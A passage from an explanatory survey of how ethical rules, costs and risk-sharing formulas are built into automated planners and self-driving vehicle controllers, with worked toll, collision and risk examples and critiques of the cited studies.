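| Highway, own identity | 10 + 5 − 6 | 9 |
| Highway, false identity | 10 + 5 − 2 | 13 |

A planner that only maximises utility will lie at the toll because the modeller rated a fine as three times as bad as a lie. If the modeller had rated a lie at −6, the dishonest plan would score 9 and the vehicle would take the side road instead.

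Jedwabny and colleagues add a norm instead. In their model, a norm is a prohibition or an obligation that applies to specified facts. The vehicle's only norm prohibits "lied" from being true. This norm is a hard constraint, so it rules out the 13-point plan. The utilities then rank the remaining plans, and the side road beats the honest highway plan by 10 to 9.

A ban and a penalty of 6 lead to the same choice here, but they can lead to different choices when more is at stake. If the highway were worth 20 and the fine were −30, a planner using the penalty would lie again, because the dishonest plan would score 24 and the side road only 10. A planner using the ban would still take the side road. Jones and Wray (2024), in *Toward Constraint Compliant Goal Formulation and Planning*, explored the choice between bans (hard constraints) and penalties (soft constraints) in a simple test domain and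 found that it also affects how an agent sets its goals and plans for them. Their agent could handle a mix of the two, settling for a good enough result when it couldn't fully satisfy every constraint.

### The missing patient

The vehicle is driving to a hospital, but the model doesn't represent why, so taking the highway is worth 5 points whether the passenger is visiting a friend or bleeding heavily. The model doesn't represent time either, so arriving by the side road earns the full 10 points however long the journey takes. It therefore omits the most obvious harm in the example, which is what a delay might do to a sick passenger.

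The omission can change the vehicle's choice. With lying banned, the honest highway plan scores 4 plus the value of taking the highway, and the side road scores 10, so the vehicle should take the highway and pay the fine whenever the highway is worth more than 6. Most people would surely value it above that for a passenger with a suspected heart attack. With the value fixed at 5, the highway plan scores only 9, and the planner takes the patient by the slower side road to avoid the fine.

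The fine is also odd because Jedwabny and colleagues say, in the workshop paper that goes with the example, that they judge consequences by the welfare of society. A fine moves money from whoever pays it to whoever collects it, so it is unclear why it should count as −6 for society. If the fine counted as zero, the honest highway plan would score 15 and beat both alternatives, so there would be no dilemma.

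### Permitted actions and permitted plans

The table gives totals for whole plans, but the workshop paper defines permission for single actions. An action is permitted if no other action possible at that moment has better consequences. Jedwabny and colleagues' example program adds up the utilities of each action's immediate effects and forbids any action that has a lower total than another possible action.

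The two methods can give different results. At the house, driving to the side road and driving to the toll both score 0, so the vehicle may do either. At the toll, presenting its own identity scores −6 and presenting a false one scores −2, so lying is the only permitted action. If the ban on lying is added, the vehicle may still drive to the toll, because that action is not wrong by itself, but it must then pay the fine. It finishes with 9 points when it could have had 10. A planner that compared whole plans would have accounted for the fine and taken the side road.

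Jedwabny and colleagues wrote the program in answer set programming (ASP), in which a programmer states rules and a solver works out which sets of conclusions fit them. Existing software can translate PDDL models into ASP. ASP is attractive because researchers have methods for tracing its conclusions back to the rules behind them. If someone asks why the vehicle may not present its own identity, the trace would show that a false identity was available and scored higher. That answer would alarm most people, so it would be useful for a designer to see it before the vehicle goes on the road.

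They also ask how ethical planning differs technically from planning with ordinary preferences, such as a preference for scenic routes. Most existing approaches, including their own, translate ethical constraints into utilities or preferences. They suggest that the difference is a greater need for explanations in ethical problems. The 2020 work shows how to express the problem in ASP but leaves the explanations, including a possible dialogue with the user, for later.

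The program also treats a possible action as permitted unless it can derive that the action is forbidden, so it permits any harm for which nobody has specified a utility or a norm.

### From ethical features to costs

Jedwabny, Bisquert and Croitoru (2021) also proposed a more general construct, the ethical rule, in *Generating preferred plans with ethical features*. A rule attaches an ethically significant feature to certain actions or states, and the designer specifies which features matter more than others. In the hospital example, one rule might attach the feature "dishonesty" to presenting a false identity, and another might attach "promptness" to arriving by the highway. The framework can represent and combine several ethical theories, so a designer can judge both actions and outcomes.

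An ordinary planner has no built-in way to represent ethical features. *Generating preferred plans with ethical features* therefore shows how to convert a planning domain with ethical rules into one with soft goals. Keyder and Geffner's method can then turn the soft goals into costs, which many standard planners accept.

The hospital example is small enough to convert by hand. Reaching the hospital becomes the compulsory goal, so it no longer needs a value. The fine costs 6 and the lie costs 2. The highway's 5 points are harder to convert, because standard cost-minimising planners generally don't accept negative costs. The solution is to charge 5 for missing the benefit, so the side road now costs 5. In simplified PDDL, lying at the toll looks like this:

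```
(:action present-false-identity
  :precondition (and (at toll) (not (barrier-open)))
  :effect (and (barrier-open) (lied)
               (increase (total-cost) 2)))
```

The side road has a cost of 5, the honest highway plan 6 and the dishonest one 2. Each cost is 15 minus the plan's old utility, so the ranking is unchanged and the planner still chooses the dishonest plan. To rule out lying, the designer can delete the lying action or give it a higher cost than any honest plan could have.

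The conversion doesn't always preserve a plan's total cost. A planner adds an action's cost every time it uses the action, so lying at three tolls would add 6 to the total. If "never lied" were instead a soft goal that the planner checked once at the end, three lies would add the same amount as one. The same problem arises when Grandi and colleagues' hospital robot sounds its horn repeatedly. A designer who thinks each lie is a separate wrong should attach the cost to the action.

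Jedwabny took the approach further in a doctoral thesis, *A preference-based approach to machine ethics for automated planning* (2022), which introduced PDDL-Ethical, an extension of PDDL for writing ethical rules, and a method for translating those rules into ordinary PDDL with action costs. Designers can therefore write the rules in PDDL-Ethical and still give the planner an ordinary PDDL file. But the planner compares only total costs, and a total of 6 could come from a fine or from three lies. Anyone who wants to know why the vehicle took a particular road has to go back to the ethical rules.

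### Having a language model draft the rules

Somebody still has to write the rules, and each new setting needs its own. The survey *Computational Machine Ethics* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2025) separates general rules, such as the principle of double effect, from rules for one domain, such as the Highway Code or the rules of the air. Beneficence, the principle of doing good to others, is so general that a planner can't use it until someone has worked out what it requires at a particular toll barrier with a particular passenger.

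In *Generation of Ethical Rules Using Large Language Models* (2026), Zhong, Song and Pagnucco give that job to a language model. Their pipeline asks the model for rules that fit both a planning problem and a high-level principle, such as beneficence or privacy, and then converts the rules into action costs. Principles2Plan puts an interface on the pipeline so that a person can correct it along the way. Zhong and colleagues describe four steps, each on its own page:

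1. The user uploads a planning domain and a problem, describes the starting situation and any assumptions, names the principles, and picks a language model.
2. The model proposes rules in ordinary English, each with its ethical features and an explanation of why the rule follows from the principle. The user can add, delete or rewrite rules, and rates the importance of each feature from 1 to 5.
3. The model turns the edited rules into PDDL-Ethical code, which the user checks against the English version.
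4. Jedwabny's method translates the code into action costs, and Fast Downward, a widely used planner, finds a plan. The page shows it beside the plan that the same planner finds without the ethical rules.

This could fix the main fault in the hospital example, because the first step's assumptions can include the passenger's condition. Suppose the user writes that the passenger is bleeding heavily. The model might then generate a rule that counts taking the slow side road as neglect, and the user might give that rule the highest rating. In the invented figures below, neglect raises the cost of the side road from 5 to 20, and lying costs 30 on any trip.

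| Plan | Leisure trip | Urgent trip |
|---|---|---|
| Side road | 5 | 20 |
| Highway, own identity | 6 | 6 |
| Highway, false identity | 30 | 30 |
| Choice | Side road | Highway, own identity |

The vehicle now pays the fine when the passenger is in danger and stays on the side road when nobody is in a hurry. However, it responds to the emergency only because a person described it. The system writes rules for the situation it is given and cannot detect that a passenger has become ill halfway through a leisure trip.

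The person's check is also limited, because reviewing the code requires knowing both PDDL and PDDL-Ethical. Zhong and colleagues intend the system partly for experts in fields such as elderly care, but recognise that these experts are unlikely to have that knowledge. A nurse who could spot a mistake in an English rule about medication could easily miss the same mistake in the code.

The ratings from 1 to 5 become costs that add up, unlike Grandi and colleagues' strict ranks. If the costs were proportional to the ratings, the planner would choose one fault rated 5 over three rated 2.

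### What 0.82 and 82.2% measure

Zhong, Song and Pagnucco tested the pipeline on nine planning scenarios in three domains, using the language model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. The generated rules had an average Sentence-BERT similarity of 0.82, and the model successfully produced the code in 82.2% of cases, "with minimal manual edits".

Sentence-BERT is a program that converts a sentence into a long list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. Comparing two lists gives a similarity score, which is 1 for identical sentences. A score of 0.82 therefore suggests that the model's rules covered the right topics, but it is much weaker evidence that the rules were correct. "The vehicle may lie to avoid a fine" and "the vehicle may not lie to avoid a fine" can score as very similar because they share a subject and nearly every word, even though they have opposite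 meanings. Even a perfect score would show only that the model's rules matched the views of whoever wrote the comparison text.

The figure for code measures whether the translation works, but code can run and still contain the wrong rule. If the model attached the penalty for dishonesty to presenting the vehicle's own identity, the planner would still accept the file and would be more likely to choose a lie than before. Some of the successes also needed small manual edits, and even with that help the model failed in nearly one case in five.

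Both figures also leave out the importance ratings, which can decide the plan by themselves, as the penalty for a lie did in the original hospital example. To evaluate whether the system behaves ethically, researchers would have to examine the finished plans. They could ask people who know the setting to judge the plans in a range of specific situations, the kind of check that Dennis and Fisher recommend.

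Zhong and colleagues call their results "not exceptional" but promising, and they accept that the prototype may need more human intervention than they would like. They report no user trial, so it is not known whether editing a model's rules takes less time than writing them from scratch, or whether people catch the bad rules.

The code figure is probably out of date, because the model they tested came out in early 2025 and language models have become far better at programming since then. *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in off-the-shelf LLMs* (2025) tested twenty language models and found that some could already write the missing actions in a planning domain, and that models might also help turn descriptions in ordinary language into planning problems. *PDDLCoder* (2026) uses language-model agents to write PDDL in several steps.

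Better programming should make failed translations rarer, but it won't settle how heavily a planner should penalize a lie or a delay. It may also create a new problem if the same model writes both the planning domain and the ethical rules. In Principles2Plan, the user supplies the domain, so a person has at least thought about which facts matter. A model that omitted the passenger's condition from the domain could easily omit it from the rules too. Neither of the two plans on the final page would then account for it, so comparing them would not reveal the mistake.

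## How have vehicle planners been made to choose in unavoidable collisions?

A car that meets a pedestrian a few metres ahead may have half a second to react, and every path it could still take may end in a collision. Goodall argued in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2014) that automated cars will sometimes crash even when their hardware and software work as intended. Engineers therefore have to decide in advance what the car does just before a crash. Researchers have proposed several rules, which differ in what the car should hit and whether it should estimate injuries at all.

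### Constraints for collisions, costs for traffic law

Thornton, Pan, Erlien and Gerdes (2017) built ethical demands into a model predictive controller. Such a controller predicts how the car would move under different commands, picks the commands with the lowest cost, carries out the first of them and then repeats the calculation. Some ethical demands become constraints and others become costs. Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, explain the reasoning, starting from a cost function for following a path:

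```
J = C₁ Σ e(i)² + C₂ Σ |δ(j+1) − δ(j)|
```

Here e(i) is the car's distance from its intended path at step i, and δ(j) is its steering angle at step j. A larger C₂ makes the steering gentler, but the car strays further from the path.

A designer could include hitting a pedestrian in this sum and give it an enormous weight. Gerdes and Thornton advise against this, because weights that differ by several orders of magnitude can make the controller's commands extreme or rapidly changing. A single sum also obscures that a pedestrian's safety matters more than smooth steering. They instead make avoiding collisions a constraint, so the car can take only paths that hit nobody, however sharply it has to steer.

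For cases where no such path exists, Gerdes and Thornton use soft constraints, which hold whenever they can and turn into very high costs when they can't. The sizes of those costs follow a ranking modelled on Asimov's laws:

1. The car should not hit a pedestrian or cyclist.
2. It should not hit another vehicle, unless avoiding one would break rule 1.
3. It should not hit any other object, unless avoiding one would break rule 1 or 2.

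To apply the ranking, the car needs to know only the type of object in front of it. Gerdes and Thornton left out injury estimates because these would require far more information than a car has. Recognition software still makes mistakes about pedestrians and cyclists, and it may not register a person's posture. Injury estimates can also create bad incentives. Gerdes and Thornton repeat Goodall's example of a car that minimises injury by hitting a motorcyclist with a helmet instead of one without, which gives riders a reason not to wear helmets.

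The drawback is that the ranking doesn't account for how severe the harm is. Gerdes and Thornton accept that a car might cause expensive damage to spare a pedestrian a minor injury. Worse, the same rules would make the car drive into a concrete wall at motorway speed, perhaps killing its passengers, to avoid knocking a cyclist's elbow.

Gerdes and Thornton treat most traffic laws as soft constraints, which penalize a path that breaks them but don't rule it out, because people routinely drive slightly over the limit or cross a double yellow line to pass a parked van. Their simulations put a car on a two-lane road with an obstacle blocking its lane. With hard constraints on both lane boundaries, the car brakes and stays there, blocking the traffic behind it. With soft constraints, it passes through the opposite lane if that lane is clear and the penalty for crossing is low, or uses the shoulder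 if the opposite lane is too dangerous.

Thornton (2018), in *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations*, ran a similar case with an autonomous vehicle on an obstructed road with a double yellow line. Thornton set the weights using virtue ethics, which judges conduct by the character it expresses. In Gerdes and Thornton's illustration, an automated taxi might give more weight to its passengers' comfort, while an automated ambulance might leave more room around pedestrians.

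These tests show how the controller weighs the law against mobility, but not how it would choose between victims, because the blocked lane doesn't force the car to hit anyone. Gerdes has since taken a stricter view of the law. In the Stanford HAI interview *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars*, he says a car should break a traffic rule only if it must to avoid a collision. On that view, a car that can stop safely behind an obstacle should presumably not cross the line just to keep moving.

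### Injury before lesser aims

Wang and colleagues (2020) also used a predictive controller, but ranked its objectives in lexicographic order, so that reducing expected injury comes before every other objective. A controller can do this by solving the problem in stages. It first finds the lowest expected injury that any available manoeuvre can achieve. It then selects, from the manoeuvres that achieve this minimum, those that do best on the second objective, and continues down the list.

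This kind of ranking has a weakness when the top objective is a continuous number, because two manoeuvres will almost never tie exactly. Suppose one manoeuvre has an expected injury of 0.300 and wrecks two parked cars, while another has 0.301 and damages nothing. The controller picks the first, although the difference is probably much smaller than the error in the estimates. A designer can fix this by treating small differences as ties, but then has to decide how much extra injury counts as small.

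The approach came from work on motion planning at the University of Waterloo. Rasekhipour (2017), in *Prioritized Obstacle Avoidance in Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, separated obstacles that a car can drive over from those it can't, and ranked the second group by how severe a crash with each would be. The controller ran in a detailed simulation and in real time on a test vehicle. *RCMS* (2023), a paper on crash mitigation, describes an earlier controller by Wang and colleagues that used a crash severity index to choose between manoeuvres. *RCMS* also gives a reason to prefer such controllers to planners that sample a fixed set of paths, because in an emergency the safe path may be so close to one that hits that it falls between two samples.

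A severity index doesn't determine whose injuries matter most. *The Engineer* reports that the Waterloo team left open whether a car should put its own occupants first or weigh everyone equally. Amir Khajepour, one of the researchers, said carmakers could integrate the system once they and regulators had settled the ethical rules. A designer could rank people as well as objectives. *Learning to Drive Ethically* (2025) describes a framework that ranks road users by priority and reduces each one's collision risk in that order.

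The later paper *Optimization of Rulebooks via Asymptotically Representing Lexicographic Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) replaces the ranked list with a single function that approaches the list's strict order ever more closely. In its examples, the method satisfied as many of the important rules as possible, even where other approaches did not.

### Claims, valences and profiles

*Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2020) presents Ethical Valence Theory, in which everyone on or near the road has a claim on how the car behaves. The claim is stronger the more badly a collision would hurt that person. The car uses the theory in place of its ordinary planner only when every available action would break at least one of three duties: to protect the passengers, to protect other road users and to obey traffic rules.

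The strength of a claim depends on estimated harm:

```
harm = c × |v_after − v_before|
c = 1 / (1 − P)
```

The first formula multiplies the change in a person's velocity by a vulnerability factor, c. In the second, P is the probability of a serious injury at the relevant speed difference. If P is 0.1, c is about 1.11. For crashes between vehicles, the planner calculates the final velocity from their masses. For crashes with a pedestrian, it assumes the car doesn't slow down, so it calculates no harm to the passengers.

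Harm counts as severe above 6.94 metres per second (25 km/h) for a pedestrian and 7.78 metres per second (28 km/h) for a head-on crash, with other thresholds for side and rear impacts. At the vehicle thresholds, the chance of a serious injury is roughly 10%.

Each person also has a valence, a rank for how strongly the public would want the car to protect them. The example uses six ranks, with young pedestrians at the top and adult passengers at the bottom. Evans and colleagues based the order on public preferences from studies such as the Moral Machine, a survey that asked people around the world whom a car should spare. The survey suggested that people in Western societies prefer to spare the young and the vulnerable. A survey can't show whether a car should act on such preferences, and Germany's ethics commission on automated driving rejects any distinction by age.

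A moral profile then settles conflicts between the passengers and everyone else. Evans and colleagues tested two:

- **Risk-averse altruism** protects the person with the highest valence, as long as the risk to the passengers is not severe.
- **Threshold egoism** protects the passengers, as long as the risk to anyone with a higher valence is not severe.

### One collision, several answers

In the paper's test case, a car with three passengers is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h). It can swerve left into another car with two people in it, go straight and hit a young pedestrian, or swerve right into a wall. If it goes straight, it has an 80% chance of hitting the pedestrian and a 10% chance of each of the other two collisions. Each swerve has a 90% chance of going as planned and a 10% chance of hitting the pedestrian instead, but the paper's calculation of expected harm to the passengers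 uses 80% for the swerves. Using 90% throughout would not change any of the choices below.

| Planned collision | Expected harm to the passengers | To the other car | To the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other car | 7.02 | 15.12 | 1.57 |
| Pedestrian | 2.46 | 1.68 | 12.57 |
| Wall | 12.64 | 0 | 1.57 |

The passengers' 2.46 in the second row comes entirely from the chance of missing the pedestrian. Hitting the other car would do them 8.77 of harm and hitting the wall 15.80, so the calculation is 0.1 × 8.77 + 0.1 × 15.80 = 2.46.

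Under risk-averse altruism, the car by default spares the pedestrian, who has the highest valence. But both ways of doing so put the passengers at severe risk, so it protects them instead and hits the pedestrian. Under threshold egoism, the car by default protects its passengers, but hitting either the pedestrian or the other car would severely harm people with higher valences, so it drives into the wall.

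At 7.5 metres per second (27 km/h), the choices reverse. Neither collision is severe any longer for the people it would hurt, so the altruistic car hits the wall and the egoistic car hits the pedestrian. Each profile protects the side it favours unless that would seriously injure the other side, as it would at the higher speed. Near a threshold, a small error in the car's speed measurement could determine whether it hits a person or a wall.

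In the same collision, Gerdes and Thornton's car would hit the wall at either speed, because their ranking puts avoiding objects last. A controller that puts expected injury first, as Wang and colleagues' does, needs a way to combine the injuries. If it adds the figures in each row, the totals are 14.2 for the wall and 16.7 for the pedestrian, so it would hit the wall. But those figures treat each vehicle as one road user. If all three passengers and both people in the other car suffer the harm shown for their vehicle, the totals become 39.5 for the wall and 23.3 for the pedestrian, so it would hit the pedestrian.

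| Rule | At 15 m/s | At 7.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians first, then vehicles, then objects | Wall | Wall |
| Risk-averse altruism | Pedestrian | Wall |
| Threshold egoism | Wall | Pedestrian |
| Lowest total harm, counting vehicles | Wall | Wall |
| Lowest total harm, counting people | Pedestrian | Pedestrian |

Evans and colleagues avoid adding up harms because they want the car to respond to individuals' claims. Their harm formula is still doubtful, because at the higher speed it gives a slightly higher value for passengers who hit the wall (15.80) than for a pedestrian hit by the car (15.71), even though the passengers have seat belts and a car body around them. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the vulnerability factor is an imperfect measure and that harm estimates will remain uncertain.

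*Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making* (2022) covers a similar case, in which a car with two occupants must hit either two pedestrians or a rigid barrier. Its method models the car's motion to predict the severity of each collision and steers towards the least severe. Better predictions would improve the numbers but wouldn't determine which row of the table a car should follow.

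### Three theories and one pedestrian

Members of the same team also tested rules that ignore valences. De Moura, Chatila and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical decision making for autonomous vehicles*, used a Markov decision process in which the car chooses among 15 combinations of acceleration and steering. In normal driving, it discards actions that lead to a collision. If every action does, it calculates each road user's expected harm and applies one of three rules:

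- The **contractarian** rule, based on the philosopher John Rawls, starts from the action that spreads harm most evenly. It then reduces the largest harm as long as nobody else's increases.
- The **utilitarian** rule chooses the lowest total harm.
- The **egalitarian** rule also adds up the harms, but weights them by how unequal they are.

In the simulation, two pedestrians step into the road and the car swerves into the opposite lane to avoid them. The researchers then suddenly move an oncoming vehicle into the car's path. All three rules make the car hit a pedestrian, at 4 metres per second under the contractarian rule, 3.1 under the utilitarian and 4.5 under the egalitarian.

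Under the contractarian rule, the car could have hit the other vehicle, with expected harms of about 3.6 to its own occupants, 6.9 to the other vehicle's occupants and none to the pedestrians. It instead chose an action that lowered the occupants' expected harms to 0.4 and 0.7 but exposed the two pedestrians to 4.4 and 4.0, because this spread the harm more evenly. Under the egalitarian rule, the car chose an action predicted to hit both pedestrians. De Moura and colleagues say the egalitarian rule had worse consequences than the others here and might need a different formula.

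The harm model contributed to these results. The speeds were too low to register on the fatality curves the researchers used, so they set everyone's vulnerability to 1. A given change in velocity therefore counted the same for a pedestrian as for a car driver. If the model had treated pedestrians as easier to injure, the theories might have disagreed about whom to hit.

### Are these dilemmas worth designing for?

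These test cases resemble the trolley problem, and critics including Himmelreich, Nyholm and Smids have questioned whether it should guide policy for automated vehicles. One objection is that such cases are rare. New Atlas reports that the Stanford project chose to study smaller conflicts, such as whether to cross a double yellow line to pass a badly parked van, because cars will meet them more often.

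The dilemmas also assume information that no car has. The bystander at the lever knows exactly who will die. Evans and colleagues' planner includes some uncertainty about the car's own movement, but its success rates are assumptions, and it receives everyone's exact position. A real car's software might misidentify a shadow as a pedestrian. If it were designed to sacrifice the passengers in a dilemma, it could then steer them into a wall when there was no pedestrian to save.

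Concentrating on whom to hit can also distract engineers from preventing the collision. De Moura and colleagues' planner, for example, calculated two seconds ahead, so it could start to swerve around a pedestrian before working out how the manoeuvre would end. In a test where an oncoming vehicle started 80 metres along the road, the car swerved, ran out of safe options and hit a wall. When the researchers extended the planning by one step, the planner found a safe path, but the calculation time rose from 60 seconds to 802, so a faster search would have improved everyone's safety more than a better theory of how to distribute harm fairly.

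Defenders of the dilemmas reply that these cases expose trade-offs already present in ordinary driving. A car that moves away from a cyclist may move closer to an oncoming lorry, which shifts risk from one person to another even if nobody gets hurt. Geisslinger and colleagues cite a European Commission expert group that treats dilemmas as a limiting case of risk management, where the question is how much risk each person faces.

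In the 2020 planner based on the Ethical Valence Theory, every collision carried the same cost during normal driving, and the ethical rules applied only once a crash was unavoidable. *Automated Driving Without Ethics* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2023) extends the theory to normal driving by adding valence weights to the ordinary cost of getting close to people. The car slows down or leaves more room for someone whose claim is stronger than its passengers', and the weight falls for someone whose claim is weaker. The chapter also argues that the people who choose the profile and the weights make the moral decision, not the car, since a program doesn't understand what its numbers mean.

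The critics are right that a good score on invented dilemmas would be weak evidence that a car is safe. Dilemmas are more useful for testing the rules, because they are an easy way to find out what a rule does before anyone installs it. For example, few people would guess from the words "risk-averse altruism" that a car following this rule spares a child at 27 km/h but hits her at 54 km/h.

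## How can a vehicle distribute risk fairly in ordinary driving?

When a car moves away from a cyclist and towards a lorry, the risk shifts only slightly on any one trip, but over millions of trips the car's preferred position affects how many cyclists get hurt. *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, 2024) uses this example to explain why a planner needs a rule for sharing risk in normal traffic. It also cites research which found that people want automated cars to minimise everyone's risk but tend to prefer one that puts their own safety first. This preference gives carmakers a reason to protect their customers first.

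Geisslinger and colleagues designed a planner to share risk fairly, and described it in a 2022 preprint and in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023. It estimates the risk each candidate path poses to every road user and includes those risks in the path's score.

### Estimating the risk of a path

The planner combines different sideways positions with different target speeds to produce a set of paths, each covering the next two seconds. In Geisslinger's early experiments, looking further ahead took more computing time without improving the driving much.

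The planner estimates the probability of a collision using a neural network that predicts where other road users will go. The network uses up to two seconds of each road user's past movement, the movement of others nearby, and a map of the lanes. For every tenth of a second ahead, it predicts a most likely position and a bell-shaped distribution around it. The planner then calculates how much of that distribution overlaps the space the car would occupy. The result covers only uncertainty about other people's movements, so a pedestrian the sensors miss adds nothing to the calculated probability.

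The harm estimate uses two formulas:

```
Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)
H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))
```

The first gives the change in velocity, Δv, of road user A in a collision with B. This change depends on their masses (m), their speeds (v) and the angle between their directions (α), and it is always larger for the lighter party. Suppose a 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 metres per second hits a cyclist from behind. She is riding at 5 metres per second and weighs 90 kg with her bicycle. Her velocity changes by 4.7 metres per second and the car's by 0.3.

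The second formula is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns the velocity change into harm (H). H is the estimated probability of at least a serious injury, meaning level 3 or higher on a standard medical scale. The term c_area depends on which part of a vehicle takes the impact. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the coefficients to US crash records, separately for people inside vehicles and for unprotected people such as pedestrians and cyclists. For the same velocity change, H is higher for a cyclist than for a driver.

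In the crash records, collisions on the driver's side looked worse than those on the other side because every moving car has a driver and many have no passenger. The researchers removed this bias by treating the two sides as equal. They also left out age and gender, as ethics committees had recommended. The model can't determine how many people are in a vehicle, so it counts a full minibus as one road user, the same as a lone cyclist.

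At each moment along a path, the planner multiplies the probability of a collision with a road user by the harm to that person, and it takes the highest result as that person's risk. It then sorts the paths into four validity levels: those the car can't physically follow, those that lead to a collision, those that exceed the maximum acceptable risk, and valid ones.

### Three ideas of fairness in one formula

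The cost for risk combines four terms:

```
J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

J_B = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ) / n           average risk
J_E = average of |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| over pairs   inequality
J_M = (largest H)^γ                     harm to the worst-off
J_R = r₁R₁ + r₂R₂ + … + rₙRₙ            responsibility
```

Here R is each road user's risk, n is the number of road users and each w is a weight. The responsibility term makes the risk to people at fault count for less. (A December 2022 version of the paper prints J_B instead of J_R at the end of the first line, which is a misprint.)

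Geisslinger and colleagues combine several principles because each can give an unattractive answer alone. A planner that only minimised average risk would expose one person to a 50% chance of a harm of 1, the greatest possible, rather than expose two people to a 50% chance each of a harm of 0.6. A planner that only equalised risk would inflict the greatest possible harm on two people with certainty rather than expose just one of them to a 10% chance of a harm of 0.1. A planner that used only the worst-off principle, which comes from Rawls, would minimise the largest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely that harm was. It would choose certain harms of 0.6 and 0.5 to two people over a 50% chance of a harm of 1 for each.

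In an invented example, a car can take path A, which passes close to a cyclist, or path B, which gives her more room but brings the car nearer to an oncoming driver. The example uses risks far higher than those in real traffic so that the numbers are easier to read.

| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to the automated car | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Risk to the cyclist | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Risk to the other driver | 0.03 | 0.05 |
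| Average risk | 0.050 | 0.053 |
| Inequality | 0.053 | 0.007 |
| Average risk plus inequality | 0.103 | 0.060 |

On path A, the three pairs of road users differ in risk by 0.08, 0.01 and 0.07, an average of 0.053. Path A has the lower average risk, but path B shares risk much more evenly, so the planner chooses B when both terms have the same weight. It would still choose B if inequality had a tenth of the weight of average risk.

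The worst-off term can change the result again. Suppose the worst possible injury is 0.5 on path A, to the cyclist, and 0.6 on path B, where the car might collide head-on with the other driver. If the exponent γ is 1, the totals are 0.603 for A and 0.660 for B, so the planner picks A. If γ is 10, the totals are 0.104 and 0.066, so it picks B. The researchers introduced γ because a harm is usually much larger than a risk and would otherwise outweigh the other terms, but γ also affects how much the cyclist's safety counts against the passengers'.

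Dividing by the number of road users also has a side effect: each person's risk counts for less against travel time when more people are in view. A cyclist facing a risk of 0.10 adds 0.05 to the average if only she and the car are present, but 0.01 if eight bystanders who face no risk are also in view. The bystanders don't change which path has the lowest average risk, but they make the cyclist's risk count for a fifth as much against the time the car could save by passing her. Geisslinger and colleagues divide by the number of road users so that the cost has the same range in any traffic. The maximum acceptable risk should prevent the worst results.

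According to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) objected in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* that the planner takes some of these principles out of context and that the principles may directly oppose each other in certain scenarios. The principles do conflict, as the example shows, but any theory with more than one value has to deal with such conflicts. It is more troubling that the conflicts are settled by weights whose values the 2022 paper didn't specify.

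### Asking people to choose the weights

Geisslinger tried to obtain them from an online survey. In each of nine questions, participants chose the fairer of two options for two people, with no mention of cars. In one example, person 1 has an 80% chance of a harm of 0.6 under option A, and person 2 is safe. Under option B, person 1 has a 70% chance of a harm of 0.4, and person 2 has a 20% chance of a harm of 1. The total risk is 0.48 either way. Option B shares the risk more equally, but option A avoids the worst injury, so the choice shows which matters more to the participant.

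Geisslinger had 247 participants after removing people who answered a question in under two seconds. On average, their answers implied weights of 53.5% for average risk, 34.7% for the worst-off and 11.7% for equality. For 80.6% of participants, the three principles could account for all nine answers, compared with about 7% of people answering at random.

Participants disagreed a lot around these averages, particularly about the worst-off, where individual weights spread over about 85 percentage points. Participants came mainly through LinkedIn and the journal article, and most were men aged 20 to 30, with Germans heavily overrepresented. The survey questions used the largest harm itself, whereas the planner raises it to the power γ, so a weight of 34.7% doesn't mean the same thing in both.

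### Two thousand simulated scenarios

In 2022, Geisslinger and colleagues compared their planner with two others: a selfish planner that minimised only the automated car's own risk, and a standard planner that ignored risk. They tested all three on 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection for testing trajectory planners. The scenarios covered cities, country roads and motorways in several countries. Some came from recorded traffic, and others were built to be dangerous.

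The ethical planner gave equal weight to average risk, equality and the worst-off. Most risks were close to zero, so the researchers compared the 100 highest for each group of road users. The car's own risk was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, but vulnerable road users faced much lower risks under the ethical one. Everyone faced less risk under either of these planners than under the standard one. Injuries in simulated crashes followed broadly the same pattern, although the ethical and selfish planners caused similar harm to other road users overall.

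Geisslinger later repeated the comparison using the weights from the survey and tested each principle separately. The table shows the total harm from all simulated crashes. "Others" includes vulnerable road users, and a total of 15 corresponds roughly to 15 expected serious injuries.

| Planner | Automated car | Others | Vulnerable road users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
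| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst-off only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| All three, survey weights | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Standard | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |

Compared with the selfish planner, the combined planner more than halved the harm to vulnerable road users but raised harm to the automated car by 0.51. Harm to people in other vehicles, calculated by subtracting the vulnerable group from "others", also rose from 3.16 to 4.23. The selfish planner still did far less harm to others than the standard one, since avoiding a collision to protect the automated car usually protects the other party too.

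The case for combining the principles is weaker. A planner that minimised only average risk did less total harm than the combined planner and did better for the car and for others as a whole. It was worse for vulnerable road users by just 0.08, a difference that a single crash could reverse. Much of the protection for cyclists and pedestrians seems to come from counting their risk at all and from using a harm formula that accounts for how easily they get hurt.

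The simulated traffic followed fixed courses and never reacted to the car. A simulated driver behind the car would run into it at low speed where a real driver would brake. The researchers therefore left out of the tests the responsibility term, which accounts for what others could do to avoid a crash. The scenarios were also unusually hard. In a 2023 competition on CommonRoad, the winning planners solved only 36% of them in the first phase and 50% in the second. For these reasons, the harm figures can't be used to predict injury rates on real roads.

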